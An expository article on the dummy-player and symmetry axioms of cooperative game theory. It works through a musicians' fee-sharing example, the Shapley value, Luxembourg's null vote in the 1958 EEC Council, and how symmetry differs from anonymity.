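# The dummy-player and symmetry axioms in cooperative games

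## Cooperative games, marginal contributions and values

The dummy-player and symmetry axioms are conditions on how to share what a group earns. Under the dummy-player axiom, a player who adds only a fixed amount to every group receives that amount. Under the symmetry axiom, interchangeable players receive the same amount. Both axioms belong to cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory whose basic units are groups of players. The other branch, non-cooperative game theory, models individual players' choices in detail. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, explains that economists want both branches because detailed models are informative, but their predictions can shift with small changes in the details, so a theory that leaves the details out is also useful.

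Let N be a finite set of n players. A coalition is any subset of N, and N itself is the grand coalition. A game is a rule v that gives every coalition S a number v(S), called its worth. This is the total that the members of S can obtain by working together without anyone else. The empty coalition has worth v(∅) = 0. Many texts call v the characteristic function. Three players form seven non-empty coalitions, so seven numbers describe a three-player game completely, while a ten-player game requires 1,023.

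This short description rests on some strong assumptions. Giving each coalition a single number makes sense only if its members can pass money freely among themselves and a dollar counts the same for all of them. The number must also not depend on the players outside the coalition, an assumption that Szopa (2014) lists in *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem*. If two musicians lose half their audience whenever a third plays across the street, no single number describes what the two can earn. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) took v(S) to be what a coalition S can be sure of winning whatever the others do, but warned that this figure is too pessimistic when the others could carry out a threat against S only by seriously harming themselves.

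### The musicians' game

*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) opens with an example. Three musicians can play an event as a duo or a trio, but not as soloists. The trio earns $900. Musicians 1 and 2 would earn $800 as a duo, musicians 1 and 3 would earn $600, and musicians 2 and 3 would earn $400. How should a neutral outsider split the $900?

Sharing in proportion to solo earnings is impossible here, since all three earn nothing alone. Even where the rule gives an answer, it is a poor one. In a similar game that Szopa analyses, a singer earns 200 francs a night alone, a pianist 300 and a drummer nothing, while the pianist and the drummer together earn 650. Proportional sharing would give the drummer none of the 650, although the pianist earns less than half that amount alone.

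The rule does not account for the difference a player makes to others. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is v(S with i) − v(S), the amount by which the worth rises when i joins. Each musician has four marginal contributions, one for each coalition they can join: the empty coalition, either of the other two musicians alone, or both together.

| Musician | Joins nobody | Joins one other | Joins both others |
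|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 800 (joining 2), 600 (joining 3) | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 800 (joining 1), 400 (joining 3) | 300 |
| 3 | 0 | 600 (joining 1), 400 (joining 2) | 100 |

The problem has no obvious answer because a musician's contribution depends on who is already playing. Musician 3 adds $100 when joining musicians 1 and 2, whose fee rises from $800 to $900, but adds $600 when joining only musician 1, who would earn nothing alone.

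Suppose each musician is paid the figure in the last column, which is what the trio would lose if that musician left. In this game the three figures happen to add up to the $900 the trio earns, but they don't in every game. If the trio earned $1,000 and the duos earned the same as before, the figures would be $600, $400 and $200, which add up to $200 more than the trio earned.

### What a value is for

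A value is a rule that assigns a number to every player in every game. It must cover every game because the outsider needs a method that also works when the fees change, or when the players are towns sharing a water main. A value is called efficient if the numbers always add up to v(N), the worth of the grand coalition. Serrano points out that the name is slightly inaccurate. Handing out all of v(N) is efficient in the economist's sense when merging two separate coalitions never lowers their combined worth, as in the musicians' game. If merging can lower it, the players might do better by splitting up.

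The numbers can be read as a fair division or as a measure. In the first case, the musicians have asked somebody to share out the $900, and every dollar has to go to one of them, so efficiency is easy to justify. In the second, the numbers estimate what a player can expect from taking part in the game, or how much difference the player makes to the result, and no money need change hands.

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the best-known value as a measure of what playing a game is worth to a player. Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) assumes that players can evaluate any prospect that might come out of a game. Having to play another game is one such prospect, so a theory that cannot assign a value to it will handle only simple situations. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *Shapley Value* (2017) keeps this interpretation and describes the value as an "a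 priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". By 1967 Shapley was treating the value as both a measurement and a way to divide gains fairly. The 1967 paper defines it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A few pages later, Shapley applies it to a landlord with a cornfield and landless peasants, calls the resulting split of the crop a "fair division" solution, and compares it with the wages that pure competition would produce.

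People who want to assign credit use values to measure contributions. *Shapley values: an introductory example*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes each actor's value as their average counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them, over all the ways the group could have formed. Efficiency is more open to dispute here. Suppose a project needs two people and fails without either. Each can truthfully claim that the whole result depended on them. A measure that gives both full credit is not incoherent merely because the credits add up to twice the result, though it can't be used to divide a payment. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that averages of marginal contributions do not generally add up to the total. An argument for an axiom can therefore be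 good when a value is used to divide a payment but weak when it is used to measure contributions.

### Axioms before rules

Suppose one outsider would give each musician $300, and another prefers $500, $300 and $100, the last column of the table. Even if they agreed on these figures, they would have no guidance for another trio with different fees. Game theorists usually start instead with general properties that a value should have, called axioms, and then work out which rules satisfy all of them. There may be many such rules, exactly one, or none, in which case they must give up at least one axiom.

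The method also shows where people disagree. De Clippel and Rozen observe that several reasonable rules share some properties, which makes those properties seem more fundamental, while other properties hold for few rules and distinguish them from the rest. Equal division is efficient and treats interchangeable players alike, but it also pays a full share to a player who contributes nothing to anybody, and anyone who defends the $300 split as a general rule has to defend that payment.

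Axioms are easiest to understand in very simple games, and the simplest useful ones are the unanimity games. For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. With three players and T = {1, 2}, the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The game is like a safe with two locks and a dollar inside, where players 1 and 2 each hold one of the keys and player 3 has none. Player 3 is a null player because their marginal contribution to every coalition is zero. Players 1 and 2 are symmetric because they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. Most people would give players 1 and 2 half a dollar each and player 3 nothing. The dummy-player axiom captures the reason for giving player 3 nothing, and the symmetry axiom captures the reason for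 giving the other two equal shares.

Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, proves that any game on a given set of players can be written in exactly one way as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number. A view about a unanimity game, such as the safe, can therefore have consequences for other games, such as the one with the musicians.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, the most widely used value, removes the dependence on who arrived first by averaging over all possible orders of arrival. In each order, the players arrive one at a time, and each is credited with their marginal contribution to the coalition of those already present. A player's Shapley value is the average of these credits, with every order counting equally. For three musicians, the average is over six orders.

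| Order of arrival | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 800 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 0 | 400 | 900 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 900 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 | 900 |
| Average | 400 | 300 | 200 | 900 |

In the fourth row, musician 2 arrives first and earns nothing alone. Musician 3 comes next and makes a duo worth $400, and musician 1 then raises the fee by $500 to $900. Every row adds up to $900 because its credits are the successive changes in worth from zero to v(N). The averages therefore also add up to $900. The same reasoning applies to any game, so the Shapley value is always efficient.

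With many players nobody writes out the orders. It is enough to know how often a player i arrives to find exactly the coalition S already there. If S has s members, the fraction of orders in which this happens is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where n! is the number of ways to arrange n players. The Shapley value of i is the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of

[s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

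For three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. Musician 1 gets 0/3 + 800/6 + 600/6 + 500/3, which is $400 again. In the safe game, the key-holder who arrives second contributes the dollar. Each key-holder is second in half the orders, so the Shapley value is one half for player 1, one half for player 2 and zero for player 3.

The musicians' figures of 400, 300 and 200 are halfway between the two outsiders' proposals, one of 300 each and the other of 500, 300 and 100. De Clippel and Rozen note that this happens in any three-player game in which players earn nothing alone and the worths of the pairs add up to twice that of the trio. Here the pairs add up to $1,800, twice the trio's $900.

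None of this justifies the Shapley value. The musicians do not arrive in a random order, and a sceptic may ask why all orders should count equally, or why orders should matter at all. The usual defence is a theorem that the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom (a null player receives 0) and additivity (the payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of the payoffs). Serrano finds the result surprising because none of these conditions, except perhaps the null-player axiom, suggests marginal contributions.

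### Shapley's memorandum and paper

Shapley first set out the value in *Notes on the N-Person Game — II* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and published a version in 1953. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced the characteristic function in their 1944 book, but their theory gave no single figure for the worth of playing an "essential" game, one in which players gain by cooperating.

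The memorandum's Axiom I, which Dubey (2018) calls "long forgotten" in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, states that the value depends only on the characteristic function. The 1953 paper built this into the definition, as nearly everyone has since. It is still a real restriction, because two trios with the same characteristic function must split their fee in the same way, even if one owes its fees to years of practice and the other to its members' appearance.

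Shapley's 1953 paper has three axioms, where most textbooks now have four. One is additivity. Another, which Shapley called symmetry and many later authors call anonymity, requires that if the players swap labels, their payoffs swap in the same way and nothing else changes. The third is the carrier axiom. A coalition T is a carrier of a game if v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every coalition S, which means that players outside T never affect any coalition's worth. The axiom requires the members of any carrier T to receive v(T) between them.

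This condition implies both efficiency and the null-player axiom. The grand coalition is always a carrier, so the players' payoffs must add up to v(N). If i is a null player, the other players also form a carrier and their worth is v(N), so they receive all of v(N) and i gets 0. Conversely, the two axioms together imply the condition. Everyone outside a carrier T is a null player and gets 0, so the members of T share v(N), which equals v(T). In the game of the safe, the carriers are {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. In the musicians' game, the only carrier is the full trio, because each musician changes the worth of some coalition by joining it.

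The names of these conditions vary a good deal between texts. In *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Sobolev calls the whole carrier axiom "efficiency". Serrano splits the axiom in two and, like de Clippel and Rozen, uses "dummy" for a null player, one who contributes nothing. In a wider sense, a dummy player adds exactly their own worth v(i) to every coalition they join, and a null player is the special case in which v(i) is zero. For example, a singer who brings in $50 alone and adds $50 to any line-up they join is a dummy player in this wider sense, but not a null player.

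## The dummy-player axiom: paying a player who adds only a fixed amount

The singer who adds $50 to every line-up is a dummy player in the formal sense too. Player i is a dummy player in a game v if

v(S with i) − v(S) = v(i) for every coalition S that does not contain i.

For a null player, the difference is always 0. *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players* (Casajus and Huettner, 2013) gives nearly the same definitions of dummy and null players. The dummy axiom requires a value to give each dummy player v(i). Since null players are dummies with v(i) = 0, every value that satisfies this axiom also satisfies the null-player axiom. Deriving the dummy axiom from the null-player axiom requires additional assumptions.

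*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), a study of voting in the European Economic Community, traces the idea of a null player to von Neumann and Morgenstern, and presumes that Shapley was the first to use "dummy player" in the wider sense. Later writers lost the distinction. For example, *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (Aziz, 2008) calls a voter a dummy if no winning coalition ever needs that voter, which makes the voter null. This doesn't affect theorems about null players, but anyone who reads "dummies receive nothing" in the wider sense will wrongly conclude that the singer should receive nothing.

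Two other kinds of player have confusingly similar names. A nullifying player reduces the worth of any coalition they join to zero. A dummifying player makes any coalition they join worth only what its members would earn separately. Neither is usually a dummy, because their effect on a coalition's worth depends on who else is in it. For example, if venues cancelled on any group that included a certain musician, that musician would be a nullifying player, and would cost musicians 1 and 2 their $800 but musicians 2 and 3 only $400.

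### Testing a player

In a game with n players, 2^(n−1) coalitions do not contain player i, including the empty one. Testing whether i is null or a dummy means comparing v(S with i) with v(S) for each such coalition S. If every difference is zero, i is null. If every difference is the same number, i is a dummy, and that number must be v(i), because v(i) is what i adds to the empty coalition. One non-zero difference shows that a player is not null, and two unequal differences show that the player is not a dummy. Musician 3 adds 0 to the empty coalition and $600 to musician 1, so these two comparisons show that musician 3 is neither null nor a dummy. Confirming that a player is a dummy requires all 2^(n−1) comparisons, which means eight for the singer in a quartet, 512 in a game with ten players and more than 500 million in a game with thirty.

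A null player adds nothing to any group, so checking only the full group isn't enough to identify one. Suppose the trio earned $800 instead of $900, the same as musicians 1 and 2 earn as a duo. Musician 3 would then add nothing to the duo, but would still add $600 when joining musician 1 alone and $400 when joining musician 2 alone. Musician 3's Shapley value would therefore be about $167. Checking solo earnings isn't enough either, since all three musicians earn nothing alone and none of them is null.

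The definition also requires the added amount to be exactly the same for every line-up. If the singer added $50 to seven line-ups and $51 to the eighth, they would no longer be a dummy, and the axiom by itself would put no limit on their pay.

### Why the fixed amount

When the singer joins the trio, the quartet earns $950, the same total the trio and the singer would earn by performing separately. Playing together therefore produces no gain or loss to share. If the four of them must divide the full $950, paying the singer anything other than $50 transfers money between the singer and the trio, and leaves one side worse off than it would be apart. At $60, the trio is left with $890, which is $10 less than it could earn without the singer. At $40, the singer would do better alone.

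That argument relies on efficiency, but another, suited to a value that measures impact, does not. Unlike the members of the trio, the singer adds the same $50 whether they arrive first, last or in between, so any average of the singer's marginal contributions is $50. It would be strange to report any other figure for their average impact.

The case for the axiom feels weaker when v(i) is negative or zero. A guest who attracts no audience and costs $30 in taxi fares has a worth of −30 and adds −30 to every line-up, so under the axiom they must pay $30. Someone may also agree that a null player contributed nothing but still want the group to support them. This objection leads to different values.

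### Dictators

In a voting game, the axiom classes a dictator, the most powerful player possible, as a dummy. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, studied games in which every coalition either wins and is worth 1 or loses and is worth 0. A player is a dictator if every coalition with that player wins and every coalition without that player loses. For example, a shareholder with 51 of a company's 100 votes is a dictator if a simple majority decides. A dictator is a dummy because they add exactly 1 to any coalition they join.

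The dictator has v(i) = 1 and adds exactly 1 to every coalition of other players, so the dictator is a dummy. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* notes that a dummy in a simple game must be either null or a dictator. A dummy's own worth is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the player is null. If it is 1, the player adds 1 to every coalition of other players, so all coalitions without the player lose and all coalitions with the player win, which makes the player a dictator.

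The axiom sensibly gives the dictator 1, the whole worth of the game, and gives everyone else 0 because they are null. Although the name is odd, the dictator counts as a dummy because cooperating with the others adds nothing. In any game, if all players but one are dummies, the last must be a dummy too. If the others leave any coalition containing that player one at a time, each takes away only their own worth, so the last player's own worth remains. Under Aziz's narrower definition, however, the dictator is the only player who is not a dummy.

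### From null players to dummy players

The null-player axiom implies the dummy axiom if the value is also additive and efficient. Suppose i is a dummy player in v. Recall that u_{i} is the unanimity game in which every coalition containing i is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Subtract v(i) times this game from v, and call the result w:

w = v − v(i)u_{i}.

The subtraction lowers the worth of every coalition containing i by v(i) and leaves the other coalitions alone. For any coalition S without i, therefore,

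w(S with i) = v(S with i) − v(i) = v(S) = w(S),

where the middle step holds because i is a dummy in v. So i is null in w. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013), in *A decomposition of the space of TU-games using addition and transfer invariance*, show that this split is always available and unique: any game in which i is a dummy is the sum of one game in which i is null and one multiple of u_{i}.

Because the value is additive, i's payoff in v is the sum of its payoffs in w and v(i)u_{i}. Player i receives 0 in w by the null-player axiom. In v(i)u_{i}, every other player is null and receives 0, so i receives v(i) by efficiency. Player i's payoff in v is therefore v(i), as the dummy-player axiom requires.

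For the quartet, the split produces one game in which the trio earns its usual fees and the singer adds nothing, and another that contains only the singer's $50. The singer receives 0 in the first and $50 in the second. The split doesn't determine how the other three musicians divide their $900. The argument doesn't use symmetry, so it also applies to values that favour some players over others.

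Deriving the dummy-player axiom from the null-player axiom requires both efficiency and additivity. A rule that pays everyone twice their Shapley value is additive and pays null players nothing, but it is not efficient, and it pays the singer $100 instead of $50. Dividing v(N) equally among all players who are not null is efficient and pays null players nothing, but this rule is not additive, and it pays the singer $237.50, a quarter of the quartet's fee.

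The proof uses efficiency only in a game where one player produces everything, so a value can satisfy the dummy axiom without being efficient in general. One example is the Banzhaf value, the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all 2^(n−1) coalitions. These averages need not add up to v(N), but the singer's is still $50. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2012), in *Axioms of invariance for TU-games*, use the dummy axiom in characterisations of both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* lists it among the three conditions that characterise the family of probabilistic values, which average marginal contributions with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The dummy axiom fixes the scale of such measures, but the null-player axiom cannot. If the weights summed to 2, null players would still receive 0, but dummies would receive double.

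### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

The standard real example of a null player is Luxembourg in the Council of the European Economic Community, where the governments of the six founding members voted. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table from a digital archive on European integration, gives the votes at the start of 1958. Germany, France and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes.

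Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the countries already in favour had exactly 11 votes. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so no group of them could total 11. Luxembourg was therefore a null player, and we can show this without making all 32 comparisons in the full test. Its lack of power was due as much to the quota as to its small weight. With a quota of 11 or 13, Luxembourg would have had some power, since the others could total 10 or 12.

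A country's share of the votes is a poor guide to its voting power, as the Community's first enlargement in 1973 shows. Luxembourg now had two votes out of 58, so its share fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. The new quota was 41. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each, which left them one short of the quota together. Luxembourg's votes were enough to make up the difference, so it was no longer null.

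Luxembourg was null from 1958 to 1972 under only one of the Council's voting rules, although textbooks often call it null without that qualification. Article 148 of the founding treaty, in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, applied this rule, which required 12 votes from any members, where the treaty required a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive. Other qualified-majority decisions needed 12 votes from at least four members. Germany, France and Italy had the 12 votes but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could complete their majority. Where the treaty specified no other rule, the Council decided by a simple majority of its members, and some decisions required unanimity.

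| Rule | Coalitions Luxembourg turns from losing to winning, out of 32 | Luxembourg's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 votes | 0 | 0 |
| 12 votes from at least four members | 1 | 1/60 |
| Majority of members | 10 | 1/6 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1/6 |

Luxembourg is decisive for only one coalition in both the second and fourth rows, but its Shapley values differ tenfold. Under unanimity, it is decisive whenever it arrives last, which happens in one order in six. Under the four-member rule, it must arrive fourth, after the three large countries, which happens in one order in sixty.

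*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* adds that every member had a veto until the end of 1965, and that a compromise in 1966 gave members an informal veto where vital national interests were at stake. It also argues that Luxembourg had influence even under the plain 12-vote rule. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by majority among themselves and cast their five votes as a bloc, Luxembourg could swing all five votes, and its Shapley value would be 0.1. This calculation is sound, but it assumes bloc voting, which the study infers from the three countries' close ties, not from voting records.

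The study's other calculation is less persuasive. It assigns credit to each link between countries that talk to each other and divides that credit equally between the two countries. Luxembourg scores about 0.1 here too. But when every country can talk to every other, this method gives a positive score to any null player in any voting game without a dictator, as the study acknowledges. Luxembourg's positive score is therefore due more to the method than to anything specific to Luxembourg.

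### Finding dummies in large games

The even-number trick works for the Council because its weights are so simple. Aziz reports that Matsui and Matsui (2000) proved that identifying null players from voting weights and a quota is NP-hard in general. A fast method that worked in every case would therefore also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

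Checking whether a voter is null can be as hard as splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. For example, the numbers 31, 27, 22, 14, 9 and 5 sum to 108, so each group must total 54. Suppose these numbers are the voting weights of six voters, a seventh voter has one vote, and the quota is 55. The seventh voter changes the outcome only by joining voters whose weights total exactly 54, so this voter is null exactly when the numbers can't be split equally. Here 31, 14 and 9 total 54, so the voter is not null. Splitting six numbers takes a minute or two, but nobody knows a method that is always quick for hundreds of very large ones.

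Small weights make the task easy even with many voters, because a computer can add the voters one at a time and keep a list of the totals they can reach. The task is also easy given a list of the minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left, although that list can be extremely long in a large game. Aziz proves that a player is null exactly when they belong to none of these coalitions, so reading through the list is enough to find the null players. Under the 12-vote rule the Council had four minimal winning coalitions: the three large countries together, and each pair of large countries with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg was in none of them, so it was null. A dictator is easy to spot in any of these formats by checking that the player wins alone and that everyone else together loses.

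Proving that a player is not null is much easier than proving that they are, because one coalition whose result the player changes is enough proof. Computer scientists call the hardest problems with this asymmetry coNP-complete. *Social Influence as a Voting System* (2012) proves that detecting null players is coNP-complete in another kind of voting game, in which a team wins if its influence spreads far enough through a network.

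In a voting game where extra support never hurts, computing the Shapley value exactly is at least as hard as identifying the null players, because the value is zero for them and positive for everyone else. Random sampling can miss a player's influence. Under the Council's four-member rule, Luxembourg changes the result for one coalition in 32, so someone who tested ten random coalitions, with repeats allowed, would have a 73% chance of seeing no effect.

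## The symmetry axiom: equal pay for interchangeable players

The dummy axiom sets the payoff of a single player. The symmetry axiom sets nobody's payoff, but requires two players to receive the same amount if either could replace the other in any group without changing what the group earns. Formally, players i and j are symmetric in a game v if

v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither.

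Casajus and Huettner use this definition. Subtracting v(S) from both sides gives the earlier condition of equal marginal contributions, which *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) uses. Both versions cover only coalitions that contain neither player, but they imply a similar equality for coalitions that contain one of them. Player i adds v(S with both) − v(S with j) to S with j, and player j adds v(S with both) − v(S with i) to S with i. These amounts are equal if i and j are symmetric, because v(S with i) then equals v(S with j).

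Testing whether two players are symmetric takes 2^(n−2) comparisons. For two of the three musicians, that means one comparison of their solo earnings and one of their earnings with the third musician. Musicians 1 and 2 both earn nothing alone, but musicians 1 and 3 earn $600 together, while musicians 2 and 3 earn $400. No two musicians are symmetric, so the axiom places no condition on how they split their $900. If musicians 1 and 3 could instead earn $800 as a duo, the same as musicians 1 and 2, then musicians 2 and 3 would be symmetric. The axiom would require equal pay for them, but it would not determine the amount.

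### Classes of interchangeable players

Every player is symmetric to themselves, and if i is symmetric to j, then j is symmetric to i. It is less obvious that if i is symmetric to j and j is symmetric to k, then i is symmetric to k. Take any coalition S that contains neither i nor k. If j is not in S either, then v(S with i) = v(S with j) = v(S with k). If j is in S, let T be the rest of S. Then

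v(T with i and j) = v(T with i and k) = v(T with j and k).

The first step replaces j with k, and the second replaces i with j. The left side is v(S with i) and the right side is v(S with k), so i and k are symmetric.

Symmetry between players is an equivalence relation, so it sorts the players of any game into separate classes. Two players are symmetric exactly when they belong to the same class, and the symmetry axiom requires all members of a class to receive the same payoff. Null players, if there are any, form a class of their own.

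A coalition's worth depends only on how many members it has from each class. Under the Council's 12-vote rule of 1958, Germany, France and Italy formed one class, Belgium and the Netherlands another, and Luxembourg a third. A coalition could include zero to three of the large countries and zero to two of the middle-sized ones, with or without Luxembourg, so there are 24 cases to check instead of 64 coalitions.

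Classes of interchangeable players also shorten calculations. In a game that Narahari describes, one big player can earn 1 with at least one of four small players, and the four small players can earn 1 together without the big one. The big player adds 1 when arriving second, third or fourth, and so has a Shapley value of 3/5. The small players are symmetric, so they split the remaining 2/5 equally and get 1/10 each, and we don't have to go through the arrival orders again.

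### Symmetry and anonymity

The symmetry axiom compares two players in the same game, whereas anonymity compares the same role in two games. For any relabelling π of the players, let πv be the game in which the coalition π(S) has the worth that S had in v. A value is anonymous if player π(i) receives in πv what player i receives in v. For example, if musicians 1 and 3 exchange numbers, an anonymous value that paid musician 1 $400 must pay the same person $400 as musician 3. The symmetry axiom does not require this, because no two of these musicians are symmetric.

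Anonymity implies the symmetry axiom. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by swapping the two players. Suppose i and j are symmetric in v, and let σ be the relabelling that swaps only them. A coalition that contains both or neither stays the same. If a coalition contains exactly one of them, σ replaces that player with the other, which leaves the worth unchanged because the players are symmetric. The relabelled game σv is therefore the same as v. By anonymity, j receives in σv what i receives in v, so i and j receive the same amount in v.

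The symmetry axiom does not imply anonymity. One counterexample is the rule that divides v(N) equally among all players whenever at least one pair is symmetric, and otherwise gives everything to player 1. This rule is efficient, and it satisfies the symmetry axiom because symmetric players always receive equal payoffs. But in the musicians' game, where no two players are symmetric, it pays musician 1 the full $900. If musicians 1 and 3 swap player numbers, the $900 goes to the other person, so the rule is not anonymous.

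This rule cannot be additive. *A Note on Equal Treatment and Symmetry of Values* (Malawski, 2020) proves that the symmetry axiom and anonymity are equivalent for additive values that are efficient or satisfy the null-player axiom.

The null-player case has a short proof using safes. Suppose two safes each contain a dollar and need two keys to open. Players 1 and 2 hold the keys to the first, and players 1 and 3 hold the keys to the second. In the game that combines both safes, players 2 and 3 are symmetric, so they receive the same amount. Player 2 is null in the game with only the second safe, so by additivity player 2's whole payoff comes from the first. Likewise, player 3's whole payoff comes from the second. A key-holder's payoff is therefore the same for both safes, whatever that amount is. Changing one key-holder at a time extends this result to all safes with the same number of keys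 and the same contents. Each safe represents a multiple of a unanimity game, and every game is a sum of such multiples, so by additivity the players' names cannot affect their payoffs.

Symmetry and additivity alone do not imply anonymity. A rule that gives every player v(1), player 1's solo worth, is additive and treats symmetric players equally, but the payoffs change if player 1 swaps numbers with someone who earns more alone. Malawski also shows that neither efficiency nor the null-player axiom is enough if additivity is replaced by a weaker condition called fairness, under which adding a game in which two players are symmetric must change both their payoffs by the same amount. However, the symmetry axiom implies anonymity without further axioms if each player's payoff depends only on that player's own marginal contributions.

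These results explain why textbooks can use either symmetry or anonymity in the standard theorem about the Shapley value. The same choice exists for some other rules, such as the prenucleolus, an efficient rule that makes the least satisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, then the next, and so on. Sobolev's 1975 theorem about the prenucleolus used anonymity, and Orshan (1993) showed in *The Prenucleolus and the Reduced Game Property* that the symmetry axiom can replace it.

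A rule can also respect some relabellings and not others. *Symmetries of Quasi-Values* (2012) studies rules of this kind that are efficient and pay null players nothing. For example, a firm's rule might not depend on which manager is which or which worker is which, but still favour managers over workers. If such a rule is additive but not anonymous, Malawski's theorem implies that it sometimes pays symmetric players different amounts.

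### Four players on a ring

The two conditions differ in a game with four players on a ring. Each pair of neighbours (12, 23, 34 and 41) earns 1, while opposite pairs (13 and 24) and single players earn 0. Every trio earns 1, and all four players together earn 2, as they would by splitting into two pairs of neighbours.

Players 1 and 3 are symmetric because each earns 0 alone and 1 with player 2, player 4, or both. Players 2 and 4 are symmetric for the same reason. Players 1 and 2 are not, because player 3 earns 1 with player 2 but nothing with player 1. If x1 to x4 are the payoffs, the symmetry axiom therefore requires only that x1 = x3 and x2 = x4. It allows players 1 and 3 to receive 1 each and the others nothing. One efficient rule with this result divides v(N) equally among player 1 and everyone symmetric to player 1, and gives the rest 0.

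Anonymity excludes that split. If every player moves one place round the ring, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 4 becomes 1. This keeps neighbours adjacent and opposite players opposite, so the relabelled game is identical to the original. All four players must therefore receive the same amount, and efficiency makes that amount 1/2.

The symmetry axiom allows players 1 and 3 to be paid more than their neighbours, though it is hard to see what could justify this, since every player has two neighbours and one player opposite. The axiom allows it because the definition of symmetric players considers only swaps of two players with everyone else fixed, and swapping only players 1 and 2 changes who neighbours whom. With five players on a ring, where each pair of neighbours earns 1 and other pairs earn nothing, no two players are symmetric, so the axiom imposes no condition.

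*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) groups players more broadly, into orbits. Two players share an orbit if some relabelling that leaves the game unchanged moves one into the other's place. Symmetric players always share an orbit, but the ring game has two classes and only one orbit. In Feys's similar example from football, team A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, and the three have identical results against everyone else. No two of them are interchangeable, since one beat the other, yet the results give no reason to rank any of the three first. Feys proves that no anonymous rule can put such teams in a strict order, which is why competitions draw lots.

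Requiring equal payoffs within each orbit is enough to determine the players' payoffs in the ring game, but it is weaker than anonymity. *Axiomatizations of Symmetrically Weighted Solutions* describes rules that respect every symmetry within a game but may still depend on the players' names, because they can apply different versions of the nucleolus, a close relative of the prenucleolus, to different games.

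### Unequal votes and equal roles

Symmetric players can have unequal resources. Suppose shareholders A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* presents this as a famous example of how far power can differ from votes. B and C each lose alone and win with A, so they are symmetric. The axiom therefore requires equal payoffs for them, although B has 49 times as many votes as C. It does not determine A's payoff.

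The classes depend on the quota as well as the votes.

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | AB, AC, ABC | {A}, {B, C} |
| 52 to 99 | AB, ABC | {A, B}, {C} |
| 100 | ABC | {A, B, C} |

B and C are symmetric when the quota is 51. Raising it to 52, without changing anyone's votes, makes C a null player and makes A and B symmetric. Even under an ordinary majority rule, players with unequal votes can all be symmetric. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* describes a game in which two of three players have much more weight than the third, but any two can win. With a quota of 51, this happens if the votes are 49, 49 and 2.

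Shareholder B might object that 49 votes cost far more than one. That objection fails if the payoffs are meant to measure influence over this decision, because B's extra 48 votes never change the result. If the shareholders are dividing the company's profits, the objection is a good one, but then the mistake is using the voting game, since v does not include what anyone invested.

### What the worths leave out

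*Proportional Values for Cooperative Games* (Zou, 2021) connects the symmetry axiom with Aristotle's maxim that equals should be treated equally, and unequals unequally, in proportion to their relevant differences. People who accept the maxim can still disagree about which differences are relevant. Under the symmetry axiom, only differences in what coalitions can earn are relevant.

In the earlier trio, musician 1 earns $800 with either of the others. Musician 2 may have rehearsed all month while musician 3 hardly practised, with no difference that audiences can hear. Or musician 3 may have a sick child to support, or have been in the band twenty years longer. None of this changes any coalition's worth, so under the symmetry axiom, effort, need and seniority cannot justify paying musicians 2 and 3 differently. A rule that pays symmetric players differently must use either their names or information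 that is not in v.

Sometimes the right response is to correct v. If musician 2 has to spend $100 on travel for every performance, the earnings of each group that includes musician 2 should be $100 lower. Musicians 2 and 3 are then no longer symmetric, and the axiom allows them different payoffs. Correcting v doesn't work for need, because a musician's sick child does not reduce what the band can earn. An outsider who wants to take need into account has to give up the axiom, perhaps by giving the players unequal weights.

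The best argument for the axiom is that an outsider who knows only v has no reason to favour either of two symmetric players, so any difference in pay would be arbitrary to that outsider. This doesn't show that equal pay is fair when other facts about the players are known. The argument is stronger when the value measures impact, because two musicians who make the same difference to every group they could join have the same impact, however hard either practised.

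### Ranking players who are not symmetric

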